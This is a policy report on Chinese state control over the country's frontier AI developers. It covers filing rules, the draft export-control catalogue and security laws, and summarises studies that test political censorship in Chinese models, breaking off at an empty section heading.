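# Chinese State Control over the Country's Frontier AI Developers

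## The companies, the state bodies and the question

About a dozen companies build China's most capable artificial intelligence models. Private founders started most of them, and they compete hard for users, staff and chips. The Chinese Communist Party leads the government, the courts and the army, and officials can halt a product or a share sale at short notice. The Party and the government bodies it leads are together usually called the party-state. Observers disagree about how far the party-state already directs China's frontier developers, the companies that train models near the most capable in the world. The extent of its control affects how the two leading AI countries would enter a period of very fast technical change.

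### The companies

Five of the developers are platforms, large technology businesses that added AI to what they already sold. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business and makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the video generator Seedance. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and trains models called Hunyuan. Baidu, the search company, released Ernie Bot, an early competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Huawei makes phones and network equipment and has its own models, but its rivals care more about its Ascend chips, which they use when they cannot get American ones.

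The independents are young companies that exist to build models. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, identifies five. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund in 2023, and its R1 model shook American share prices in early 2025. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in Beijing in 2023. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, in 2019. It makes the GLM models and began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax, which Yan Junjie co-founded in Shanghai in 2021, began trading there a day later. Jiang Daxin, who used to work at Microsoft, founded StepFun, also in Shanghai, in 2023.

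The division between platforms and independents is blurred, because Tencent has invested in all five independents and Alibaba in three. New developers also keep emerging. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players among these companies. They are comparatively small, but they have made several of the strongest models.

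All of these companies trail the best American models, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined score from many benchmarks, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap comes from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Rankings also change quickly. The earlier Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

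The gap between Chinese and American models is more usefully measured in months than in points. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, downloads Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may copy and run, and tests them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that June 2026 model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. A few weeks earlier, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. As a government body, CAISI has an interest in the result, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a steady gap at the time.

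Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the most flattering figure for China, a 3% gap, which Mint reported in *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. It compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. When the leading models score this close together, a small difference in points gives almost no indication of how far behind one is in time. The figure also hides weak spots. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier systems on tests of hacking skill in July.

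The fairest estimate of the gap in late 2026 is half a year, perhaps somewhat more. The nine months in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection that assumes American companies get better at blocking distillation (training one model on another's answers) and Washington keeps closing off the chips that Chinese firms rent elsewhere in Asia. All these figures compare public releases, so they leave out any stronger model that a company keeps for its own use.

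Six months is a small gap given the difference in resources. Qian, of the policy institute GovAI, estimates in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025. Any support the Party-state has given these companies has not made them rich by American standards.

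### The state bodies

The Politburo, some two dozen senior Party members under Xi Jinping, is at the top. It sets the direction of policy but does not write rules for chatbots. It often does this through signals that lower officials learn to read, such as a study session on AI in April 2025 at which Xi warned of unprecedented risks. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, coordinates research policy across the ministries. It publishes very little, so claims about its part in AI are hard to check.

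Companies deal mostly with five state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content, and a company must complete its filing procedure before opening a chatbot to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, drafts the economic plans and steers large investments. The industry ministry oversees manufacturing, telecoms and chips. The science ministry shapes research programmes and does the staff work for the Party's science commission. The commerce ministry controls exports, including those of certain technologies, and has a say over foreign deals.

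Provinces and cities hand out subsidies, build research parks and compete to attract companies. The government of Liaoning, a province in the old industrial north-east, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party through a military commission rather than to the ministries, and a policy called military-civil fusion encourages it to draw on civilian firms.

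These bodies do not always pursue the same aims, and the leading agency has changed over time. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divide the years since 2017 into four periods. The science ministry led the first, when investment was heavy and rules were few. The CAC dominated the second, which began in 2020. In that period the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the share sale of its affiliate Ant. In the third, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and while the Chinese economy was in trouble, the planning ministry gained influence and the rules softened. The researchers listed the leading agency as "TBD" for the fourth, which began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

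One explanation is that control moves in a cycle, with leaders tightening it when they think China is strong in technology and loosening it when they feel behind. This fits the record, but four periods in eight years are limited evidence for a general rule. In the earlier periods, the economy and technological confidence also moved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Since 2025 the two have diverged, with developers confident and the economy weak. If the cycle is real, the gap that reopened in autumn 2026 should lead officials to loosen control, provided they interpret the benchmarks as Artificial Analysis does.

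### Four degrees of control

People who disagree about whether the Party-state controls Chinese AI often mean different things by "control". A hypothetical laboratory in Chengdu helps to distinguish these meanings.

Veto is the state's power to stop a release, a deal, a purchase or a trip. For example, the internet regulator can refuse to let a laboratory open a finished chatbot to the public. That refusal does not determine what the laboratory's researchers work on next.

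Steering means influencing choices that the company still makes itself. For example, a city offers the company cheap electricity if it builds its next model for factories, and an official mentions over dinner that Beijing would be glad to see it use Chinese chips. The founder may refuse, but will lose something by doing so.

Under allocation, a ministry with 50,000 advanced chips might give the laboratory 20,000 and its closest rival none. The researchers still pick their own experiments, but the ministry has decided how large those experiments can be and which of the two companies can keep competing. A ministry could allocate money or staff in the same way.

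Command is the strongest form of control, in which the state sets the research goals and directs the work. For example, a commission might give a laboratory two years to build a system that can do AI research by itself, appoint the laboratory's chief scientist, move a rival's team into the building and review progress each month.

For the comparison with the United States, a regime is state-led if the state holds the power of allocation or command over the leading developers. Veto and steering alone are not enough, because most governments hold some veto over their technology companies and nearly all steer them.

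This report separates the degrees of control because a state's power to stop things does not give it the power to make them happen. A state that can block every product, deal and flight may still be unable to make a laboratory discover something. To direct research well, officials need to know which line of work is promising, or to find people who know and will tell them the truth. They can refuse permission without either. People also tend to treat evidence for one degree of control as evidence for another. For example, an official who takes an engineer's passport has vetoed a journey but has not changed the engineer's research programme.

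The degrees of control blur at the edges. An unused veto can still shape what a company does, because a company that expects a refusal will avoid whatever would provoke it. After DeepSeek's rise, Carnegie Endowment researchers expected a similar effect, in which developers that once had wide latitude might hesitate to depart from norms they sensed in the Party apparatus. Scarcity blurs the next boundary too, because a laboratory that depends on one ministry for all its chips has good reason to go along with that ministry's ideas. There is still a large difference between a founder who guesses what officials would dislike and one who receives a research plan from them.

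### Gradual takeoff and the question

Takeoff is AI researchers' term for the transition from present systems to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A sudden takeoff lasts days or weeks, perhaps inside one company, and follows a single advance such as a system that improves itself faster than people can follow. A gradual takeoff takes years and has many visible steps, such as software taking over one kind of office work and then another, a model finding security flaws faster than engineers can repair them, or a few firms buying up much of the new electricity supply.

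The speed of a takeoff matters here because governments need time to notice a change, debate it, write rules and find people to enforce them. The CAC was quick for a regulator when it published draft rules for chatbots in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, and final ones in July. Eight months would be too long in a sudden takeoff, and whoever ran the decisive laboratory at the start would probably still be running it at the end. Over several years, a government can act repeatedly, for example by licensing models, buying stakes in companies, directing chips to the firms it prefers, or merging the companies into one national project.

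A familiar forecast for the United States is that private companies will lead at first, and the government will take a larger part as AI systems become more dangerous and more useful to the armed forces, until it may end up in charge. Does China start with the state already in charge?

One answer is that China is already state-led, because the Party-state can get the companies to do what it wants, whoever their shareholders are. The rival answer is that China has private competition under a state veto. On this view, companies choose their own research and compete for customers, and the state can stop them but does not run them.

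American debate often assumes the first answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that if democracies slow their AI work by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects" will overtake them. That phrase covers both a company that fears censors and one that takes orders from the military, and the two would behave differently in a race.

The large number of developers Gul describes does not by itself show that competition is private, because a state can also run rival organisations, as the Soviet Union did with its aircraft design bureaus. The companies' origins are better evidence. WireScreen finds that none of the five independents began as a state-owned firm, and that state money came in later, mostly through funds. That money can still bring influence, though how much cannot be determined from the filings.

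### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can decide between the two answers, because each covers only part of control. Laws show what officials may do, but not whether they do it. Tests of what Chinese models will say about forbidden subjects can reveal obedience over content, which is very different from obedience over research. Ownership records name the shareholders, but WireScreen itself warns that votes, board seats and nominee arrangements can each separate ownership from control. Military tenders show that the PLA wants to buy something, but selling to an army does not put a supplier under its orders. Data on computing power come closer to showing who controls allocation, if one can find out who decided where the chips went and not just where they are.

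Reports of officials pressuring a particular company are the closest thing to direct evidence of control. They usually rely on unnamed sources, and they may make intervention look more constant than it is, because newspapers do not report the weeks in which officials left a company alone. Official statements of aims are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of control because they are easy to issue. Qian complains that American observers keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. She is writing about capability, but it is easy to make the same mistake about control and treat a plan for companies to serve national goals as proof that they do.

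## What the written rules let the state do

China has no single AI law. It regulates AI through a series of narrower measures, each covering one kind of service or risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, lists ten of these measures, one still in draft, and six standards and guidelines. The State Council, China's cabinet, put comprehensive AI legislation into its work plan in May 2026 but gave no date. For now, the written rules affect a frontier developer mainly when it offers a model to the Chinese public or sends a model, or the know-how behind it, abroad. A few older security laws apply at all times.

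### Opening a model to the public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services came into force on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Providers are responsible for what their models produce and must keep out content that endangers national security or the socialist system, as well as ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Article 4 also requires them to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues.

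Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The CAC added that exclusion after its first draft. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, test it and let its own engineers use it without having to file anything with the CAC under the Measures. A model for an army command post is also excluded, since it is not offered to the public. This would be a large gap in a takeoff, because the most important AI system in the country might be one used only to speed up research inside the company that built it.

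A newer rule covers choices that researchers make long before a launch. In April 2026 the industry ministry, with ten government departments, issued trial measures for the ethical review of AI technology. According to DLA Piper, reviewers look at how a developer selected its training data, whether its algorithms are sound and whether people can control the result. It is too early to know whether the review will become a veto over projects or a formality that a company's own committee signs off on.

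Among public services, only those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must file. The phrase is vague, but it clearly covers general chatbots, which can influence what millions of people think about a strike or a scandal.

In outline, a company files by testing its own model and writing a safety assessment. It sends the assessment to the CAC office in its province, along with an account of its training data, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the papers, tests the model with its own questions, and may require the company to fix the answers. It then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public register, and the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product. A business that builds an app on another company's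 filed model only has to register with the local office (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026).

The filing works as permission here, although in other parts of Chinese administration a filing is a notification. Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to everybody until 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures came into force. If a company launches without permission, regulators can fine or blacklist it, suspend the service or its business licence, or block the product.

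### The tests behind a filing

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document (TC260-003) that sets numerical standards for these broad content duties, which would otherwise be hard to check. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright, and explains how companies should test for them. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

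| What the company checks | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it ought to refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at least 95% |
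| Questions it ought to answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at most 5% |

A company could easily pass the 95% refusal test by making its model refuse anything political. The 5% ceiling on refusing questions the model should answer prevents this, because those questions include ones on China's political system, history and national heroes. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

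A model can answer one test question in ten badly and still pass, which is a looser standard than many outsiders would guess. The company writes the question bank and marks the answers itself, although the provincial office's own questions limit how much it can inflate the results. Nothing in the table measures capability, so a model that could break into a power station's network would pass if enough of its answers met the content rules. Researchers have tested how closely actual models follow those rules.

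A national standard of the same name, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company is not formally required to comply. However, it also contains guidance on how to file, and a company that ignored it would have little to support its filing with the CAC.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert recorded 72 more for March and April, or more than one a day. That brought the total to 868, not counting about 530 apps that local offices had registered.

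Hundreds of firms hold the licence, which suggests that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) checks for forbidden content and then admits nearly any company, rather than deciding who may compete. But the register lists only successful applicants. The CAC does not publish how many applicants it rejected, how long successful applicants waited, or what they changed to gain approval, so the number of licences does not show how strictly it uses its veto.

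### From the July meetings to the October draft

The state controls technology transfers abroad mainly through its technology export catalogue. Exporters may send most technology out of China freely and only have to record the contract. They need a licence for technology on the restricted list and may not export technology on the prohibited list.

The government has used the catalogue before when a particular deal was at stake. In 2020 it added algorithms, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold. That gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation software. The revision of July 2025 added lithium-ion battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the addition as a sign that China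 is confident it leads the world in that field. Neither case closely matches AI, where China does not lead, though some of its open-weight models are very strong.

In the early summer of 2026, the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to China's best AI models, including unreleased ones. Officials from the planning ministry attended. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of them said the limits under discussion would cover both open and closed models. One said officials discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and the limits might have applied only to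 future models.

In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts suggested a tiered scheme. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or unpublished. A Supreme People's Court journal printed a summary of the roundtable, which gives the idea some official standing but does not make it policy.

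The Reuters story relied on anonymous accounts of meetings, which deserve caution. The 16 October draft supports its outline, because the commerce ministry did move to control exports of advanced models. But the draft was much milder than the July talks had suggested. It left API access alone and promised automatic licences for open-source releases, so foreigners would largely keep their access.

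Company lobbying is one plausible reason the rule is mild. In the ministry's question-and-answer statement, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), officials say they listened fully to the views of major companies, though they would say that in any case. Beijing also had its own reason, since cheap open models have won Chinese AI a large following overseas. Either way, the ministries consulted developers for months and left most of their export business intact, so they were not treating the companies as subordinate units.

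### What the draft catalogue covers

The commerce and science ministries proposed 40 new entries, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Of the AI entries, six would go on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The prohibited entries mainly concern security. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's summary, lists AI that writes and disguises malicious code, high-performance agents for defence or core government systems, and models that companies train on China's "core data" (the most sensitive class under Chinese data law) and then offer as a service.

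For frontier developers the restricted list matters more. It includes the core technology of any model that meets one of the following conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the moment of export.

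According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, core technology here includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training. Other restricted entries cover chip design and the software that ties together clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used the figure of 10^26, as the threshold for reporting to the government. The ministry said it had consulted international practice.

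At least two Chinese models already exceed the size threshold. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as another model above the threshold. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Unless the ministry raises the threshold, it will soon cover the flagship model of every developer that scales up in the same way. The ranking condition depends on what competitors release, so a smaller model could need a licence one month and not need one a few months later.

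According to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the draft would require a licence only for a large model that was also trained on "important data". This is the class below core data and covers information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Both law firms instead read size and important data as separate entries, so a 3-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text would need a licence to leave China on their reading but not on Bloomberg's.

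The lawyers are probably right that the important-data test and the core-technology entry are separate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models that meet certain safety conditions and whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data, but they note that these models are still subject to the entry on core technology. That would make little sense if the two were a single test.

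The draft exempts a great deal from the controls. API calls, apps, websites and online software are exempt even when they use a restricted model, because the customer gets answers while the weights stay in China. A light version that runs on a phone or laptop is also exempt. Giving a foreign customer the weights to run on its own machines counts as an export. So does installing the model in the developer's own cloud abroad, but that can qualify for an automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, suggests that companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep growing abroad on these terms while Beijing sees more of what leaves the country.

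Technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers is exempt. The ministry also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-sourcing, and Global Times, a Party newspaper, reported that such exports could go ahead once the company had registered. A company therefore needs a full licence to sell its weights to one German carmaker but gets an automatic licence to release them to the entire world, which is odd from a security standpoint. The rules make more sense if the aim is to keep valuable know-how and whole companies out of foreign hands while Chinese open models continue to spread.

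### Registration, and what followed

The new entries are only a proposal, but since 16 October, the day they were published, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the commerce ministry's website, even for a deal already under way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that this applies to transfers of ownership to a foreign entity, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. Registrants must state the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value.

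Registration is not a licence, and the ministry presented it as a way to learn what companies export. Exporters decide for themselves whether they must register. Still, the ministry has to process the form before anything is exported, so it can delay an export by processing the form slowly. Even if the register were used only for information, it would show officials which company is about to send which technology to whom.

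DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly reported to have registered. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that both had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, a stronger word than the post used. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the announcement named no model versions, destination countries or permit documents. The announcement came six days after the rule and conveyed that AI companies could carry on as usual, so it reads in part as reassurance for nervous developers and their foreign customers. It also suggests that officials regard an open release as something to register.

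Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The 2025 battery revision took from January to July to go from draft to rule, and at a similar pace the AI entries would become rules in the spring of 2027.

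### Duties without clear limits

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law is usually cited to argue that Chinese companies must do whatever the state asks. It obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

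Several Western governments have treated Article 7 as a general power to make companies work for the state, most prominently in the dispute over Huawei's telephone networks. Huawei commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which concluded that Chinese law does not empower the state to make equipment makers install back doors. Defenders of this narrow reading point to the words "in accordance with the law" and the lack of any stated procedure for ordering a company to build something. Critics reply that a company would have nowhere to take its objection, because the Party leads both the courts and the intelligence services, and the duty of secrecy would keep the request from becoming public.

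The critics have the stronger argument in practice. A narrow reading protects a company only if a judge is willing to apply it against the security services, and it is hard to name a case in which one has. Some specialists in Chinese law add that the wording scarcely matters, because officials who can close a business do not need Article 7. This is probably true, and if so, the article is weak evidence of how much pressure companies face.

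Read broadly, the article lets an intelligence agency demand a company's user data, its staff's help or a copy of its model. The agency might also be able to demand a special tool, such as a version of the model tuned to find flaws in foreign software, which would amount to control over one task. Even so, a company that has to meet these demands can still choose its own research programme.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. Those bodies must first go through an approval procedure. A company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force unless Chinese authorities agree. The law also created the classes of core and important data, which the draft export catalogue extends to models. Under the draft, a company that trained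 a model on important data might need a licence to send the weights abroad, even if it sent none of the data.

The Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a general clause on AI, under which the government will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The clause sets out the government's intentions but creates no specific obligations for companies until regulators write detailed rules under it.

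The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives the state far stronger powers in an emergency. Once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian resources, presumably including data centres, and give companies military production tasks. These are powers of allocation, and to some extent of command, but they depend on a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. A war over Taiwan would clearly qualify, but it is unclear whether an American lead in AI ever could. That question is important in a gradual takeoff, in which the threat might build for years without any obvious moment to declare it.

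### One model, from launch to export

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory in Chengdu has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, mostly on web text, books and computer code. The Interim Measures did not require it to get permission before training. Ethics reviewers might have asked some questions about data and control. For six months, the laboratory's own engineers use the model to write software and plan experiments, without any involvement from the CAC.

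The laboratory then wants to launch a chatbot, so it tests the model. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it ought to answer. It refuses only 270 in the first sample and fails, so the engineers retrain it on politically sensitive subjects and test it again. The provincial office finds further faults and returns the file once. Central regulators in Beijing could still reject the application, and no published rule sets a deadline for the CAC's decision. This stage causes the greatest delay, and the laboratory's domestic income depends on getting through it.

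Selling access to a model abroad through an API is easier. When the model stays in Chengdu and customers in Jakarta send it requests, the export catalogue does not apply, though data laws still might if the requests contain personal information.

Next the founder decides to publish the weights. The model has 2.5 trillion parameters, which is over the size threshold, so on the lawyers' reading the draft covers it regardless of its training data. Today the laboratory has to register before publishing. If the draft's rules survive in the final catalogue, it would need a licence, which the ministry has promised to grant automatically for open-source releases. But if the laboratory had used core data, such as data from the power grid, the model could fall on the prohibited list, where the automatic licence is not available and the ministry could refuse the release.

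The exemption for technology in the public domain also leaves a question of timing. Weights are exempt once they are on the internet, but putting them there is itself the export, so a laboratory presumably cannot avoid the rule by publishing first and claiming the exemption afterwards. The final text will have to make this clearer, because a released model cannot be recalled and a later penalty would not keep it in China.

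Finally, a Gulf investment fund offers to buy a controlling stake. The change of control must be registered, and foreign-investment rules would require a separate review. Officials have already forced Meta to undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus, so the founder has reason to expect trouble. Each refusal in this example stops something the laboratory had chosen to do, without requiring it to build a different model.

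### From the text to its use

Much of the wording leaves decisions to officials, so it is impossible to tell from the texts whether they treat companies alike. "Social mobilisation capabilities" could describe a recipe app with a comments page, and a place in the world's top ten depends on which ranking is used. Two laboratories with the same model could therefore be treated very differently under the same rules if one dealt with a friendly provincial office and the other was caught in a campaign against its industry. This vagueness adds to the influence officials have over companies by holding a veto, even when they don't use it.

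Chinese regulators often leave strict rules unused for years, so a harsh text may describe a power that officials hold in reserve. The written peacetime rules give the Party-state a broad veto over launches, transfers and takeovers, but only limited means of steering developers. They give it no general power to allocate chips or set a laboratory's research goals. The one statute that comes close applies only after the country has mobilised.

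## Tests of what Chinese models will say

A company can meet the content rules by putting a filter around its model or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. A filter blocks some questions before they reach the model and deletes some answers before the user reads them, and the company can quickly switch it off for foreign customers. Trained avoidance is part of the model's weights and is copied along with them, which suggests that the rules affected how the company built the model.

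When a model's weights are open, outsiders can test whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training. A tester downloads the model, runs it on a private machine with no filter, and puts the same questions to it and to the company's official app or API. If the official service refuses and the private copy answers, the refusal came from a filter. If both refuse, it probably came from training. The form of the refusal is also a clue, because a filter tends to return an error message or a blank, while a trained model writes an apology or a slogan. The comparison does not work for closed models, and it can mislead if a company runs a different version from the one it published.

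### The same questions to Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Four models were Chinese (Baichuan, Zhipu's early ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American, from OpenAI and Meta. Pan and Xu asked each question in about 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for every model except Ernie Bot, in English. They counted a short answer containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, a method that agreed with human readers more than 90% of the time.

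When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded. The difference in accuracy was less clear. The Chinese models missed the key facts entirely in 8% to 22% of their answers and the American models in 6% to 10%, so the ranges overlap. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship, or it could be a fabrication of the kind any model produces when its training data contains little about a person.

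Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so their figures reflect both what the model had learned and any filtering by the provider. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before any of the current Chinese models existed.

CAISI measured how often models repeat the Party's claims, which they can do without refusing to answer. It asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

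Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 also scored about 26% in Chinese. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones, so they do not show that Chinese models became more compliant during the autumn.

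### Running the weights without the filter

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They wanted questions that R1 avoided for political reasons rather than ordinary safety reasons. They derived 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had deleted, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that any of three American models flagged as harmful and kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 evaded.

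In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and produced a stock paragraph praising China. In the rest, it refused outright. It behaved this way even when run on private machines instead of DeepSeek's servers.

The 10,030 figure is the number of failures collected, not a rate of censorship. A second test, in which GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, is a better guide to R1's censorship. R1 evaded more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics, including every question on 66 of them. Since all the topics came from censored articles, the result shows how thoroughly R1 avoids forbidden subjects, but not how often an ordinary user would notice the evasion.

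The researchers then put the 10,030 questions to R1 in other languages and to related models.

| Model and language | Questions evaded |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100%, by selection |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six small models DeepSeek distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776, an American company's retrained R1, English | 0% |

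Image tests by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank founded by the Australian government, more directly separate the effects of filters from those of model weights. For *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and Uyghur rallies, and added control pictures without a Chinese political theme. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each picture and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Zhipu's GLM 4.5V, through both the developer's own international service and an American host.

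Through Alibaba's service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive pictures. Most of the failures were error messages about "inappropriate content", which suggests a filter. On the American host, Qwen responded to 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese, and the model itself wrote almost all the remaining refusals. Alibaba therefore appears to use both a filter and refusals by the model, with the filter causing most of the failures. GLM returned blanks on most of the sensitive topics through Zhipu's service but responded to nearly everything on the American host, so its refusals came almost entirely from Zhipu's filter.

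Models that responded to most prompts were not always frank. Even on American servers, GLM and Qwen tended to omit words such as "crackdown" when describing pictures of Tiananmen, and to use words such as "order" and "unity". The filters were also cruder than the training. Through Alibaba's service, Qwen failed to respond to 15% of the control pictures, which were mostly of foreign protests, including Black Lives Matter marches. On the American host, it described them all.

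### Retraining the weights

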